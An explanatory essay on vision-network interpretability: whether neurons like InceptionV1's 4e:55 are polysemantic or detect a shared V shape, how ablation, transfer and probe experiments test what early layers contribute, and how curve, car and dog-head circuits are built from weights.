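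Cammarata says interpreting the neuron took six years because people describe pictures with nouns. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. Using this approach, he counted more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that he calls pose neurons, each of which responds to a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. In a language model, he found a neuron that activated on "pr", apparent gibberish from web addresses, and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the gibberish and found that it contained "pr" words.

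The fifth-layer neuron that Zeiler and Fergus traced to grass is an older case of the same kind. But they had better evidence for their interpretation than the photographs alone, because the deconvnet's reconstruction showed the grass and left out the objects in front of it. For 4e:55, the optimised images seemed in 2020 to be evidence against a shared property, because they contained things as different as whiskers and bonnets.

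That argument from 2020 is weaker than it sounds. If optimised images differ from one another but all excite the neuron, their differences show what can change without stopping the response. Interpreting the neuron requires finding what all the images share, and a shared outline is easy to miss when one image has fur and the next has chrome. The cat legs are harder to explain this way. Two legs can form a V, but so can branches, scissors and open books, so this description is too broad to predict much about which images will excite the neuron.

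### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata argues that most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. He gives the example of a language model neuron that first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

IBTimes UK presents the cat-and-car neuron as an example of such offshoots, but a shared V shape is a different kind of explanation. Everything that activates a V detector contains a V, whereas an offshoot only has to resemble the response it developed from, so the first and last responses in a chain may have nothing in common. To confirm a shared property, a researcher needs new images that have it. Confirming a chain of offshoots requires saved copies of the network from different stages of training, to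 see whether the responses appeared in the expected order.

Cammarata has done some of this second kind of work. He retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They turned out to be spreading to related subjects rather than random ones.

He also tested whether a shortage of neurons causes superposition. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Then he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered coarser categories rather than mixing more unrelated things. One neuron might respond to many kinds of car, where a larger network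 had separate neurons for particular cars. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to mix unrelated things, the smallest versions should have done so the most.

This seems to be the best evidence in the essay, better than the V shape, because it comes from changing the supposed cause and observing the effect. It still depends on someone's judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable". Zimmermann and colleagues ran a stricter prediction test, in which none of the newer networks did better than InceptionV1. The results don't directly contradict each other, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested different networks and sampled neurons at many depths, while Cammarata concentrated on the last layer. Running their test on Cammarata's retrained networks would show whether the neurons are really clearer or only look clearer.

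Cammarata now says that nothing in the network recovers the car feature hidden among the dog neurons. Without a later neuron that recombines the pieces, there is no reason to say the feature is stored there. He and Olah never showed another circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other in print. The superposition hypothesis could still be true of other networks, but its original example in InceptionV1 no longer supports it.

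### How loosely to define one meaning

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The do-it-yourself neuron shows what he could mean. Each step in its growth is reasonable, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, and by the 2020 definition they'd be right. If a chain of resemblances counts as one meaning, it's hard to name a mixture that wouldn't count, since cats lead to foxes, foxes to flames, flames to candles and candles to birthday cakes. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata advises counting a neuron with several meanings as a single unit whose meanings belong together,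 and so he concedes a good part of what people meant by polysemanticity.

Cammarata argues that a neuron that responds to seemingly unrelated images isn't necessarily evidence of superposition. He writes that the most important question is why those things share a neuron. If they share it because they resemble one another, the grouping shows something about how the network sorts images. But the grouping shows almost nothing if they share the neuron only because they rarely appear together, and then you need an autoencoder to separate them.

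Nanda also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that someone may understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of having the complete picture. This worry applies to the V shape. The published examples are images that excite 4e:55 and a few that don't. A V could account for the strongest activations while the weaker ones come from something else that later layers also use.

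Other critics' objections had less to do with vision. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. That is a fair description of an interpretation based on a five-second look at a picture grid, but much less fair to the work on retrained networks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, which may well be true but doesn't affect what is known about 4e:55.

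Most of the public argument was about language models. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B (a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, though he warns that the number depends on where he sets the thresholds. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger language models need more neurons to process each piece of text, though a smaller share of their total. Interpreting all of those neurons therefore takes longer, but the finding isn't evidence about what any single neuron means.

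*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study by members of Anthropic's fellows programme, examines what such neurons contribute to the model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron activates for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it adds the name "John".

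Here the neuron's activations share an effect, which a gallery of inputs would never show. The finding concerns text, so it doesn't establish what 4e:55 does, but the same approach would work on an image classifier. If 4e:55 mainly strengthens later neurons that respond to pointed outlines, that supports the V-shape interpretation. If it strengthens one set of neurons for cats and another for cars, the 2020 reading becomes more plausible again.

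### Scoring neurons against a fixed list

When people argue about whether a description is too loose, one remedy is to fix the permitted descriptions in advance. Bau, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Network Dissection* (2017). They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to more than a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole set. They enlarged the grid of activations to the size of the image and marked the region above the threshold. Then they compared that region, *A*, with the region people had marked for a concept, *B*:

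IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two regions match perfectly and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over all the images and counted a neuron as a detector for its best-scoring concept if the ratio was above 0.04.

Suppose the strongest activations of a neuron like 4e:55 cover 1,000 pixels, half of them on cats and half on cars, and that people marked 4,000 pixels as cat and 8,000 as car. The score for cat is 500 / (1,000 + 4,000 − 500), or 0.11. The score for car is 500 / 8,500, or 0.06. Both are above the cut-off, but cat scores higher, so the method would report a cat detector, and a reader who saw only the label wouldn't know that the neuron also responds to cars. The method also couldn't report a V shape unless someone had marked V shapes in the images. Automatic labelling had the same problem when it matched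 a neuron for left-pointing whiskers to "cat".

The fixed list is more useful for comparing whole sets of neurons, because a bias in the list affects both sets. Bau and colleagues took a late convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and replaced its neurons with random combinations of them by rotating the activation space. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the rotated layer had matching detectors for about 80% fewer distinct concepts. So individual neurons line up with nameable concepts far more often than random directions do. This supports Cammarata's view that neurons are a sensible place to start, though it doesn't rule out that many of them respond to two or three things.

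### Predicting the response to new images

Free description can cover shapes that nobody thought to put on a fixed list, but it also allows almost anything. Testing predictions can constrain it. Someone who believes that 4e:55 responds to V shapes should be able to predict, before running the network, how strongly the neuron will activate on images that weren't used to form the idea.

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), does this for a language model. A second model used short descriptions of neurons to predict whether a neuron would activate on a passage. Its predictions were usually right, although the alternative was random text, which made the comparison easy. More impressively, new text written from the descriptions activated neurons more strongly than anything in a huge collection of existing text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues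 also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The equivalent for 4e:55 needs images on which the rival descriptions disagree. The predictions might look like this:

| Test image | Responds to V shapes | Responds to cats and cars separately | Responds to cats and cars, grouped by their V shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare V in black lines | High | Near zero | Moderate |
| The corner of a pool table | High | Near zero | Moderate |
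| A cat's face with a round outline | Low | High | Moderate |
| A snail's shell | Low | Low | Low |

The pool table is some evidence against the 2020 reading, but how much depends on how strongly the neuron activates. A response nearly as strong as the one to cats would be hard to explain without the V. A weak response would fit the revised essay better. In either case, a defender of superposition could still count pool tables among the unrelated things the neuron responds to.

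The negative examples need the same care. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron doesn't activate for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The shell is a poor test, because every description in the table predicts a low response to it. The dobermann is more interesting because its narrow muzzle and often cropped, pointed ears could easily have led someone who knew only that the neuron responds to "pointy objects" to predict a strong activation. If the correct description is a V of a particular width, angle or size, an experimenter has to say so before measuring. Otherwise, each failed prediction can be used to refine the description without being acknowledged as a failure.

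An experimenter could use drawings to find out which widths and angles the neuron responds to, as was done for the curve detectors. This would mean varying the opening of the V, turning it upside down, gradually rounding its point, and recording the activation each time. The remaining questions would require photographs. These should include some that activate the neuron only moderately, because people's predictions in the study by Zimmermann and colleagues were much worse for images with less extreme activations.

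The most informative photograph would be of a cat, altered to make its face round but leave its fur, eyes and whiskers unchanged. If the activation falls sharply, the neuron was responding to the V. If it hardly changes, the neuron responds to something else about cats, and its response to the pool table needs another explanation.

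## Testing whether early-layer features matter for the label

If we set every activation in AlexNet's first layer to zero, the network gives every photograph the same label. The second layer gets its entire input from the first, so once those activations are constant, everything after them is constant too. This would happen whatever the first layer detected, so the result doesn't show that edge detectors matter.

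A useful experiment has to test something more specific, such as which early detectors the network needs, whether training had to produce them, or whether they serve particular categories. These questions can have different answers. For instance, a network could depend completely on its edge detectors and still do just as well with hand-designed ones.

### Removing layers and training again

One way to avoid the trap is to remove a layer and train the shorter network from scratch, which lets the remaining layers adapt. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, AlexNet got worse whichever of its five convolutional layers the researchers removed, even though each holds only about 1% of the weights. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers in groups from their own copy of AlexNet, with these top-1 errors:

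| Layers removed | Error on training photographs | Error on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 40.5% |
| 7 | 27.4% | 40.0% |
| 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Removing layers 3 and 4 raises the error rate on new photographs by 4.9 percentage points, and removing layers 6 and 7 raises it by 4.3. If these increases added up, removing all four layers would give an error rate of 49.7%, but the actual rate is 71.3%. Either pair can apparently make up for much of the loss of the other. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that a minimum depth matters more to the network's performance than any individual section.

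The training errors suggest that the shortened networks fail for different reasons. Without layers 6 and 7, the network fits its training photographs better than the full network but does worse on new ones. This may partly be a side effect of removing those layers, because doing so also removes dropout, a technique that discourages memorising by randomly switching off half of their neurons at each training step. The network without all four layers gets 71.1% of even its training photographs wrong, so it is failing to fit the task rather than memorising.

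None of this tests the edge detectors, because every row includes layers 1 and 2. Removing those layers wouldn't help much either, since the next layer would then receive the pixels and probably learn edges itself. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, remark that when a network trained on photographs learns any other kind of first-layer filter, people suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings.

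The last row gives some idea of how well a network can classify using simple features. That network has only layers 1, 2 and 5 and the final classifier, and it labels 28.7% of new photographs correctly. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would be correct 0.1% of the time.

### Reading the category from each layer

Zeiler and Fergus also measured how well each layer's activations predict an image's category. They kept their ImageNet network fixed and trained a linear classifier, which chooses a class using weighted sums, on the activations of one layer at a time. Researchers call this a linear probe. The photographs came from two smaller collections, Caltech-101 and Caltech-256, named after their approximate numbers of categories. A few of these photographs also appeared in ImageNet, so Zeiler and Fergus first removed the duplicates from the ImageNet training set and retrained their network.

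On Caltech-101, the probe's accuracy was 44.8% with layer 1, 66.2% with layer 2 and 86.2% with layer 5. Layer 7 did no better than layer 5. On the harder Caltech-256, accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 65.6% with layer 5 and 71.7% with layer 7.

A weighted sum of activations can extract more information about the category from later layers, even though those layers can't contain more of it. The network computes layer 5's activations from layer 1's, so layer 5 has no information about the picture that layer 1 lacks.

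A small example shows the difference. Suppose pictures of one class contain either a vertical edge or a horizontal edge, and pictures of another class contain both or neither. Two edge detectors with activations *v* and *h*, each 0 or 1, carry everything needed to tell the classes apart, but no weighted sum of *v* and *h* can do it. Now add a neuron in the next layer:

c = max(0, v + h − 1)

The later-layer feature c is active only when both edges are present, so v + h − 2c is 1 for every picture in the first class and 0 for every picture in the second. A linear probe that fails on the earlier layer would therefore reach perfect accuracy on the later one, even though the later layer has added no information.

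The 44.8% for layer 1 is well above the 1% or so expected from guessing. It is also close to the 46.5% that Zeiler and Fergus got by training their whole network from scratch on the same 30 images per class, which is far too few for a network of that size. But Zeiler and Fergus didn't run the same test on a first layer with random weights, so we can't credit the learned edge detectors with all of that accuracy. This omission is especially serious for Caltech-101, because Yosinski and colleagues recount that in 2009 Jarrett and colleagues got nearly as good results on that dataset with random filters as with learned ones, as long as rectification, pooling and normalisation followed.

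A probe also says nothing about use. It would find the same information in layer 1 if layer 2 threw all of it away.

### Reusing layers for categories they never saw

Yosinski and colleagues tested whether a layer's features are specific to particular categories. They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two groups of 500, A and B, and trained a network much like AlexNet on each. They then built new networks in three steps.

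1. Copy the first *n* layers from the network trained on A, and freeze them so that further training can't change them.
2. Give the remaining layers fresh random weights.
3. Train those remaining layers on group B.

If the network with the copied features is as accurate as one trained on B throughout, those features are general, at least for B. As a control, the researchers also made a "selffer" network, whose copied layers came from the network trained on B itself. Its frozen layers already suit the task, so any loss of accuracy must come from the cutting and retraining.

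A network trained entirely on B classified 62.5% of images correctly. Accuracy was almost unchanged when the first one or two layers came from a network trained on A, although those layers had never been trained on any of B's classes. This is strong evidence that the earliest features aren't specific to categories.

Borrowing three layers lowered accuracy slightly, and borrowing four to seven lowered it more. Increasing specialisation doesn't explain all of this decline, because the selffer networks, used as a control, also lost accuracy with three to six frozen layers, especially with four or five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the control's loss to co-adaptation, meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers adjust to one another while they train together, and retraining the upper layers alone doesn't restore that arrangement. With six or seven frozen layers, the selffer networks nearly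 recovered while the networks with borrowed layers didn't, so most of the loss there comes from specialisation.

A random split makes the test fairly easy. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, and six or seven of them land in each group, so both networks learn about cats. The researchers made a harder version, with 551 man-made classes in one group and 449 natural ones in the other. They placed 68 classes by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and bananas with the natural ones. With seven borrowed layers, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split.

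They also tried copying layers without freezing them. These networks were on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than ones trained only on B. The earlier training on other categories seems to have helped, since selffer networks trained for just as long didn't show the gain.

However, features can be general without being important. A first layer that passed the pixels on unchanged, for example, would also transfer perfectly from A to B. To find out whether the edge detectors contribute anything, we have to compare them with untrained filters.

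### Whether training had to produce the early layers

Yosinski and colleagues compared learned early layers with random ones by freezing random weights in the first *n* layers and training the rest as usual. Accuracy fell quickly with one and two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. Even layers transferred from a network trained on man-made things to one classifying natural things, or the reverse, did better than random ones. Learned early filters therefore matter for the label in this architecture.

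The collapse at three layers is limited evidence about random filters because training didn't converge, and the researchers point out that other settings might have made random filters work much better. They also used a different rectification function from Jarrett's group and a deeper network, so the two results on random filters don't really contradict each other.

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained a network, reset one layer to the random weights it had before training, and tested the network without retraining it. They called the layer ambient if accuracy hardly changed, and critical otherwise.

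In a small, fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, resetting the first layer severely damaged performance, while resetting any other hidden layer had very little effect. Every image also passes through the second layer, so the first layer's position in the chain can't explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a network has more capacity than it needs, only the first layer has to learn, while the others can act as random projections. A random projection is a set of weighted sums with random weights, and a large enough set preserves most of the differences between its inputs.

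But ambient layers still matter. Giving any single layer in this network new random weights, instead of its original starting weights, reduced accuracy to chance. The other layers had trained alongside those starting weights, so the network could work without what an ambient layer had learned only if that layer still had its original starting weights.

VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, had a similar pattern on small photographs, with critical layers near the input and ambient layers near the output. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread through the network, often where one stage ends and the next begins. Within a stage, a shortcut carries each block's input past the block, so the trap described at the start of this section doesn't apply in the same way.

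For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of doing without what the blocks learn, leaving out the first block of each stage. The errors were:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| One block reset after training (average) | 38.5% | 32.4% |
| All these blocks frozen at random weights from the start | 44.4% | 35.8% |
| All these blocks removed before training | 41.5% | 41.5% |

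The other blocks of ResNet-152 can supply most of what any single block contributes. The blocks still matter collectively, because resetting many at once usually ruined the networks. Zeiler and Fergus found something similar when they removed four layers instead of two. Random blocks were clearly better than no blocks in ResNet-152 but worse than none in ResNet-50, so the value of an untrained layer depends on the network around it. The errors are high because the researchers left out batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training, but the main patterns remained when they put it back.

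### The same few filters at every depth

In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024) argue that a small set of filters suits visual data in general, and that networks converge on it at every depth, whatever their task. They therefore dispute part of the usual summary of this work, which is that early layers are general and late layers are specialised. Their disagreement is with the claim about late layers.

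Their main evidence comes from ConvNeXt, which splits each convolution into two steps. The first, called a depthwise convolution, runs a separate flat filter over each channel instead of one filter across all the channels at once. The second mixes the channels by taking weighted sums across them at each position.

Babaiee and colleagues repeated the man-made and natural split with this network. They copied and froze only the flat filters, then trained everything else on the natural classes. The network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network trained entirely on those classes. Shuffling the filters randomly among the layers lowered accuracy only to 86.2%. When they kept only the filters from the first three layers and repeated them through the rest of the network, accuracy was again 86.9%.

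This result about filters is remarkable, but it doesn't show that deep neurons detect general features. Suppose a deep channel is active wherever there is a dog's ear. A vertical-edge filter with rows (−1, 0, 1) applied to that channel responds at the left-hand border of an ear. The same filter could appear in the first layer, but here the feature it detects is specific to dogs. That specificity comes from the mixing weights, which Babaiee and colleagues retrained.

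Their test on ResNet-50 is more relevant to features, because that network has no such split and they froze all 49 of its convolutional layers completely. It kept 92.5% of its original accuracy on the natural classes, far more than the 2014 network did. Smaller ResNets kept much less, closer to the 2014 result. Since the smaller ones also have shortcuts, Babaiee and colleagues conclude that shortcuts aren't the main reason for ResNet-50's result. They take the better performance of larger networks as evidence against specialised late layers.

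The width of the last hidden layer could also explain the improvement. With every convolutional layer frozen, only the final classifier can learn, so the test is a linear probe of that layer. The layer has 512 neurons in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 but 2,048 in ResNet-50 and the larger versions, which is where the improvement appears. A probe with four times as many activations may do better on new classes even if each neuron is just as specialised. Narrowing ResNet-50's last layer to 512 neurons and repeating the test would help show whether width is the cause.

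Babaiee and colleagues also reversed the 2014 procedure in ResNet-18 by freezing the late layers and training the early ones. By the original reasoning, their results would mean that the late layers are general and the early ones specialised, the opposite of the usual conclusion. The outcome of any freezing experiment depends partly on how well the unfrozen layers can adapt to the frozen ones, which is why the selffer control is so important.

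They did use that control when they moved flat filters between datasets. A small ConvNeXt classified cat and dog breeds better with filters learned from about 50,000 hand-drawn sketches than with filters learned from the 4,000 pet photographs themselves. Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, however different the subject matter. The amount and variety of data seem to matter more for these filters than the categories do.

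In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) reduced the set of filters to eight. They used an autoencoder to compress each filter from several trained networks to a single number, generated 50 candidate filters from evenly spaced values of that number, and repeatedly discarded the one that mattered least. A second search around the best candidates produced the final eight, which resemble a blur, a spot detector (a narrow blur minus a wider one), and edge detectors.

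Researchers replaced each of the 49,632 flat filters in the largest ConvNeXt V2 with a scaled and shifted copy of whichever of eight filters fitted it best. Without retraining, accuracy fell only from 86.3% to 82.8%. When they used eight random filters instead, accuracy fell to chance.

The random filters are a weak control because the rest of the network had trained with the original filters, so almost any badly fitting replacement would ruin its accuracy. Ten evenly spaced candidates from the same autoencoder were not random, yet they gave an accuracy of only 2%. Training a network around fixed filters is a fairer test, and Babaiee and colleagues report that networks with the eight filters frozen from the start reach over 80% accuracy on ImageNet.

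Those eight filters still came from trained networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) replaced them with idealised versions computed from formulas for smoothing an image and taking differences between neighbouring points. A reduced ConvNeXt with these filters was almost as accurate as one that learned its own. So this type of network doesn't have to learn edge detectors, although it still has to learn how to combine their outputs. Babaiee and colleagues point out that the eight filters also closely resemble receptive fields in the visual systems of mammals. Like AlexNet's edge detectors, though, the filters aren't specific to any category.

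### Silencing one neuron at a time

Experiments on whole layers can't identify which detectors a network needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, therefore silenced individual neurons by fixing their activations at zero for every image, then measured how much the network's performance suffered. They compared this with each neuron's class selectivity:

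selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

Here μ₁ is the neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for whippets and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. An edge detector that averages 1.1 for its best class and 1.0 for the rest scores about 0.05.

In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, silencing highly selective neurons hurt performance no more than silencing unselective ones. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, selective neurons were less important, mainly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading.

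Silencing a neuron in an early layer also did more damage than silencing one in a later layer. Layer size explains this difference, so it isn't evidence that early features are especially important. The CIFAR-10 networks have 64 neurons in each of the first two layers and 512 in each of the last three, so silencing one neuron removes 1.6% of an early layer but only 0.2% of a late one. A fair comparison would silence the same share of each layer.

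A neuron's measured importance also depends on the value that replaces its activation. Fixing neurons at their average activation did more harm than fixing them at zero, even though it seems gentler.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that silencing one neuron can greatly reduce accuracy on individual classes while barely changing overall accuracy. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they silenced a fifth-layer neuron that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. These figures are consistent because an average drop of 0.2 points over 365 classes is a total of 73 points, of which these two classes account for 38.

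For more than half the neurons in that layer, silencing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. We should be a little careful with this figure, since the worst of 365 classes will always show some decline by chance. But the affected classes were usually related to what the neuron responds to. Silencing a waterfall neuron halved accuracy on waterfalls and also lowered it on fountains and hot springs. Silencing the ten most informative neurons for a class lowered its accuracy by more than 40 points on average, while silencing randomly chosen neurons made a negligible difference.

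So the two studies are compatible. A selective neuron can be essential to bedrooms and nearly irrelevant to the average over all classes.

We can't learn much about edge detectors from either selectivity result, because an edge detector is selective for a feature, not a class. Morcos and colleagues say they didn't measure feature selectivity, but Ukita did in 2018. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Ukita found that silencing neurons that strongly prefer one orientation reduced accuracy more than silencing neurons with a weak preference. This is the most direct evidence here that oriented detectors contribute to the label.

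*Selectivity considered harmful* also identifies a limit shared by all these experiments. Silencing a neuron can show whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether the network needed to learn that kind of neuron. For example, a network that never learned a bed neuron might recognise bedrooms by their curtains instead.

### How much the label depends on simple features

Even if the early layers provide simple features, the network may replace them with more complex ones before it assigns a label. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) tested this in a ResNet-50. They extracted 10,000 features from the last hidden layer, each a direction in its activation space, and used linear probes to find how early in the network each one became readable.

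For each layer, they calculated *R²*, the share of the variation in a feature's strength that a linear probe can predict from that layer's activations. If we scale the features to have a variance of 1, the complexity score is

K = 1 − (average of R² over the layers)

In a four-layer network, a feature with *R²* values of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1 has a complexity of 0.075, while one with values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 has a complexity of 0.65. The simplest features in ResNet-50 were mostly colours, such as those of grass and sky, along with lines, background blur and watermarks. The most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs.

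The shortcuts seem to carry simple features to the end of the network with little change. From about the third block onwards, they held nearly all the information about the 100 simplest features. The network built the 100 most complex features gradually, using both the shortcuts and the blocks.

Fel and colleagues then measured each feature's importance as the average size of its contribution to a class score over many images. Class scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so a feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by a weight. Simple features tended to contribute most by the end of training, though this pattern was absent after one pass through the data. The most important 1% of features also became simpler during training, which means that they became available in earlier layers.

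This measure gives better evidence that the network uses a feature than a probe alone does, because it includes the weights that produce the class scores. But it would count a feature as important even if the feature added the same amount to every class score and so couldn't affect the label. A measure based on differences between class scores would avoid this.

A feature can be simple without being detected by an early neuron. Even if a probe can read the colour of grass from the first block, the final feature may get its signal by another route. Finding the early neurons responsible would require dividing the class score into their separate contributions. The complexity score is also based on the assumption that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this is false early in training, so the apparent simplification of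 features during training is harder to interpret.

If the network does rely heavily on grass and sky, its labels may depend on the setting as much as on the animal. Tests with drawings and sketches can examine this. But the complex features also matter. When the researchers removed them progressively, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features" because each one contributes little by itself but the network needs them as a group.

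## Tracing how early features are combined into a category

Silencing the bed neuron in an AlexNet lowers the network's accuracy on bedrooms, but this doesn't show how the network gets from detecting edges to detecting beds. Any explanation has to involve the weights between layers. Olah and colleagues call a set of features and the weights that connect them a circuit. They argue that people can read small circuits as algorithms, and that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

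### Reading weights as a recipe

A neuron in a later convolutional layer takes the activations of many earlier neurons, at several positions around its own, and combines them in the usual way:

activation = max(0, b + Σ w(c, p) · a(c, p))

Here a(c, p) is the activation of earlier neuron c at relative position p, such as "one step up", and w(c, p) is the weight for that neuron at that position. The weights for each earlier neuron form a small grid. The earlier neuron's activity at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

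We can't interpret the grid of weights between two neurons until we know what the earlier neuron detects, which is one reason researchers seldom looked at weights beyond the first layer. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) suggests labelling each neuron with an image optimised to activate it, as a programmer would give a variable a readable name. If that image misrepresents what the neuron detects, we will misunderstand how the network combines its features.

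Here is an invented car detector that takes input from a window neuron and a wheel neuron, each at six positions:

```
window weights     wheel weights
 1   1   1         -1  -1  -1
-1  -1  -1          1   1   1
```

Let the bias be −1, and let each window or wheel produce an activation of 1. A car has a window at the top centre and wheels at the bottom left and right.

| Picture | Weighted sum plus bias | Activation |
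|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Upside-down car | −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4 | 0 |
| One window at the top, no wheels | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |
| Three windows along the top, no wheels | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2 | 2 |

A car and an upside-down car contain the same parts, so the detector distinguishes them only by how those parts are arranged. But its output is a single number, which a later neuron can use without receiving the positions of the wheels.

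The last row shows a mistake that we can predict from the weights alone. This detector would respond as strongly to a row of windows on a railway carriage as to a car. If the collection had few trains, the photographs that activate the detector most might all show cars.

### The curve circuit

The best-studied real example is the family of ten curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer 3b. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects an early curve detector to a 3b detector with the same orientation, and the strong positive weights in this grid lie along a curve. The 3b neuron therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up to make a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

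These negative weights probably cancel an unwanted response in the inputs. According to *Curve Detectors*, the early neurons also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, while the 3b neurons don't. Suppose an early "upward" detector outputs 1 for an upward curve and 0.3 for a downward one, and a "downward" detector does the reverse. A neuron that subtracts the second output from the first gets 0.7 for the upward curve and −0.7 for the downward one, and rectification turns the −0.7 into 0.

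The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the 3b detector, so once we understand one detector in the family, we understand much about the others.

Earlier tests had shown that the neurons respond to photographed and drawn curves. Olah and colleagues added three checks that use the weights:

- The input weights implement a plausible method of detecting curves, with no sign of a second cause of activation, although many small weights remain unexplained.
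- The neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, and they use the curve detectors as expected.
- Hand-written weights produce similar neurons.

As a final check, Olah wrote a short Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network. Olah describes it in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* as a reimplementation of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up from simple edges to curves. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compares the hand-written neurons with those in InceptionV1 on drawn curves. The hand-written neurons respond much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

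Writing the neurons by hand is a demanding test, because someone who had misunderstood the circuit would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. It shows that the recipe is enough to detect curves, but not that it accounts for everything the learned neurons do. The hand-written neurons are less robust to changes in colour and texture. To find out whether this difference affects the label, a researcher could replace the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the hand-written ones and measure the network's accuracy.

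### Circles, cars and dog heads

InceptionV1 builds circle detectors by combining detectors for differently oriented curves at different points around the circle. In layer 4a, shape detectors start to merge with object detectors. Neuron 4a:406 at first seemed to detect upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a tilted-circle detector.

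A neuron in layer 4c is a real version of the invented car detector. It has positive weights for windows at the top of its receptive field and for wheels at the bottom. *Visualizing Weights* also shows this arrangement by generating an optimised image for the combined input weights at each position, which produces a grid with windows above wheels. If a neuron like 4e:55 really has several unrelated inputs at the same position, this method would be confusing, because a single image can't show them all.

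The 4c neuron is the car detector whose output seemed to spread across dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata's objection to that example of superposition is about what happens to the car feature after 4c, so it doesn't affect the account of how earlier features combine to form the neuron.

The dog-head circuit is more elaborate and covers four layers. Over three of them, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, one for heads facing left and one for those facing right. Neurons that detect a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. Other neurons then combine the two pathways and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

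Olah and colleagues point out that this combination behaves partly like an "exclusive or". Suppose *L* and *R* are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at the same place. Because the two pathways inhibit each other, they output max(0, L − R) and max(0, R − L). A neuron that adds these outputs 1 if only one head is present and 0 if both are present at equal strength. The real circuit is less tidy because eyes, fur and snouts also influence the final neurons by more direct routes.

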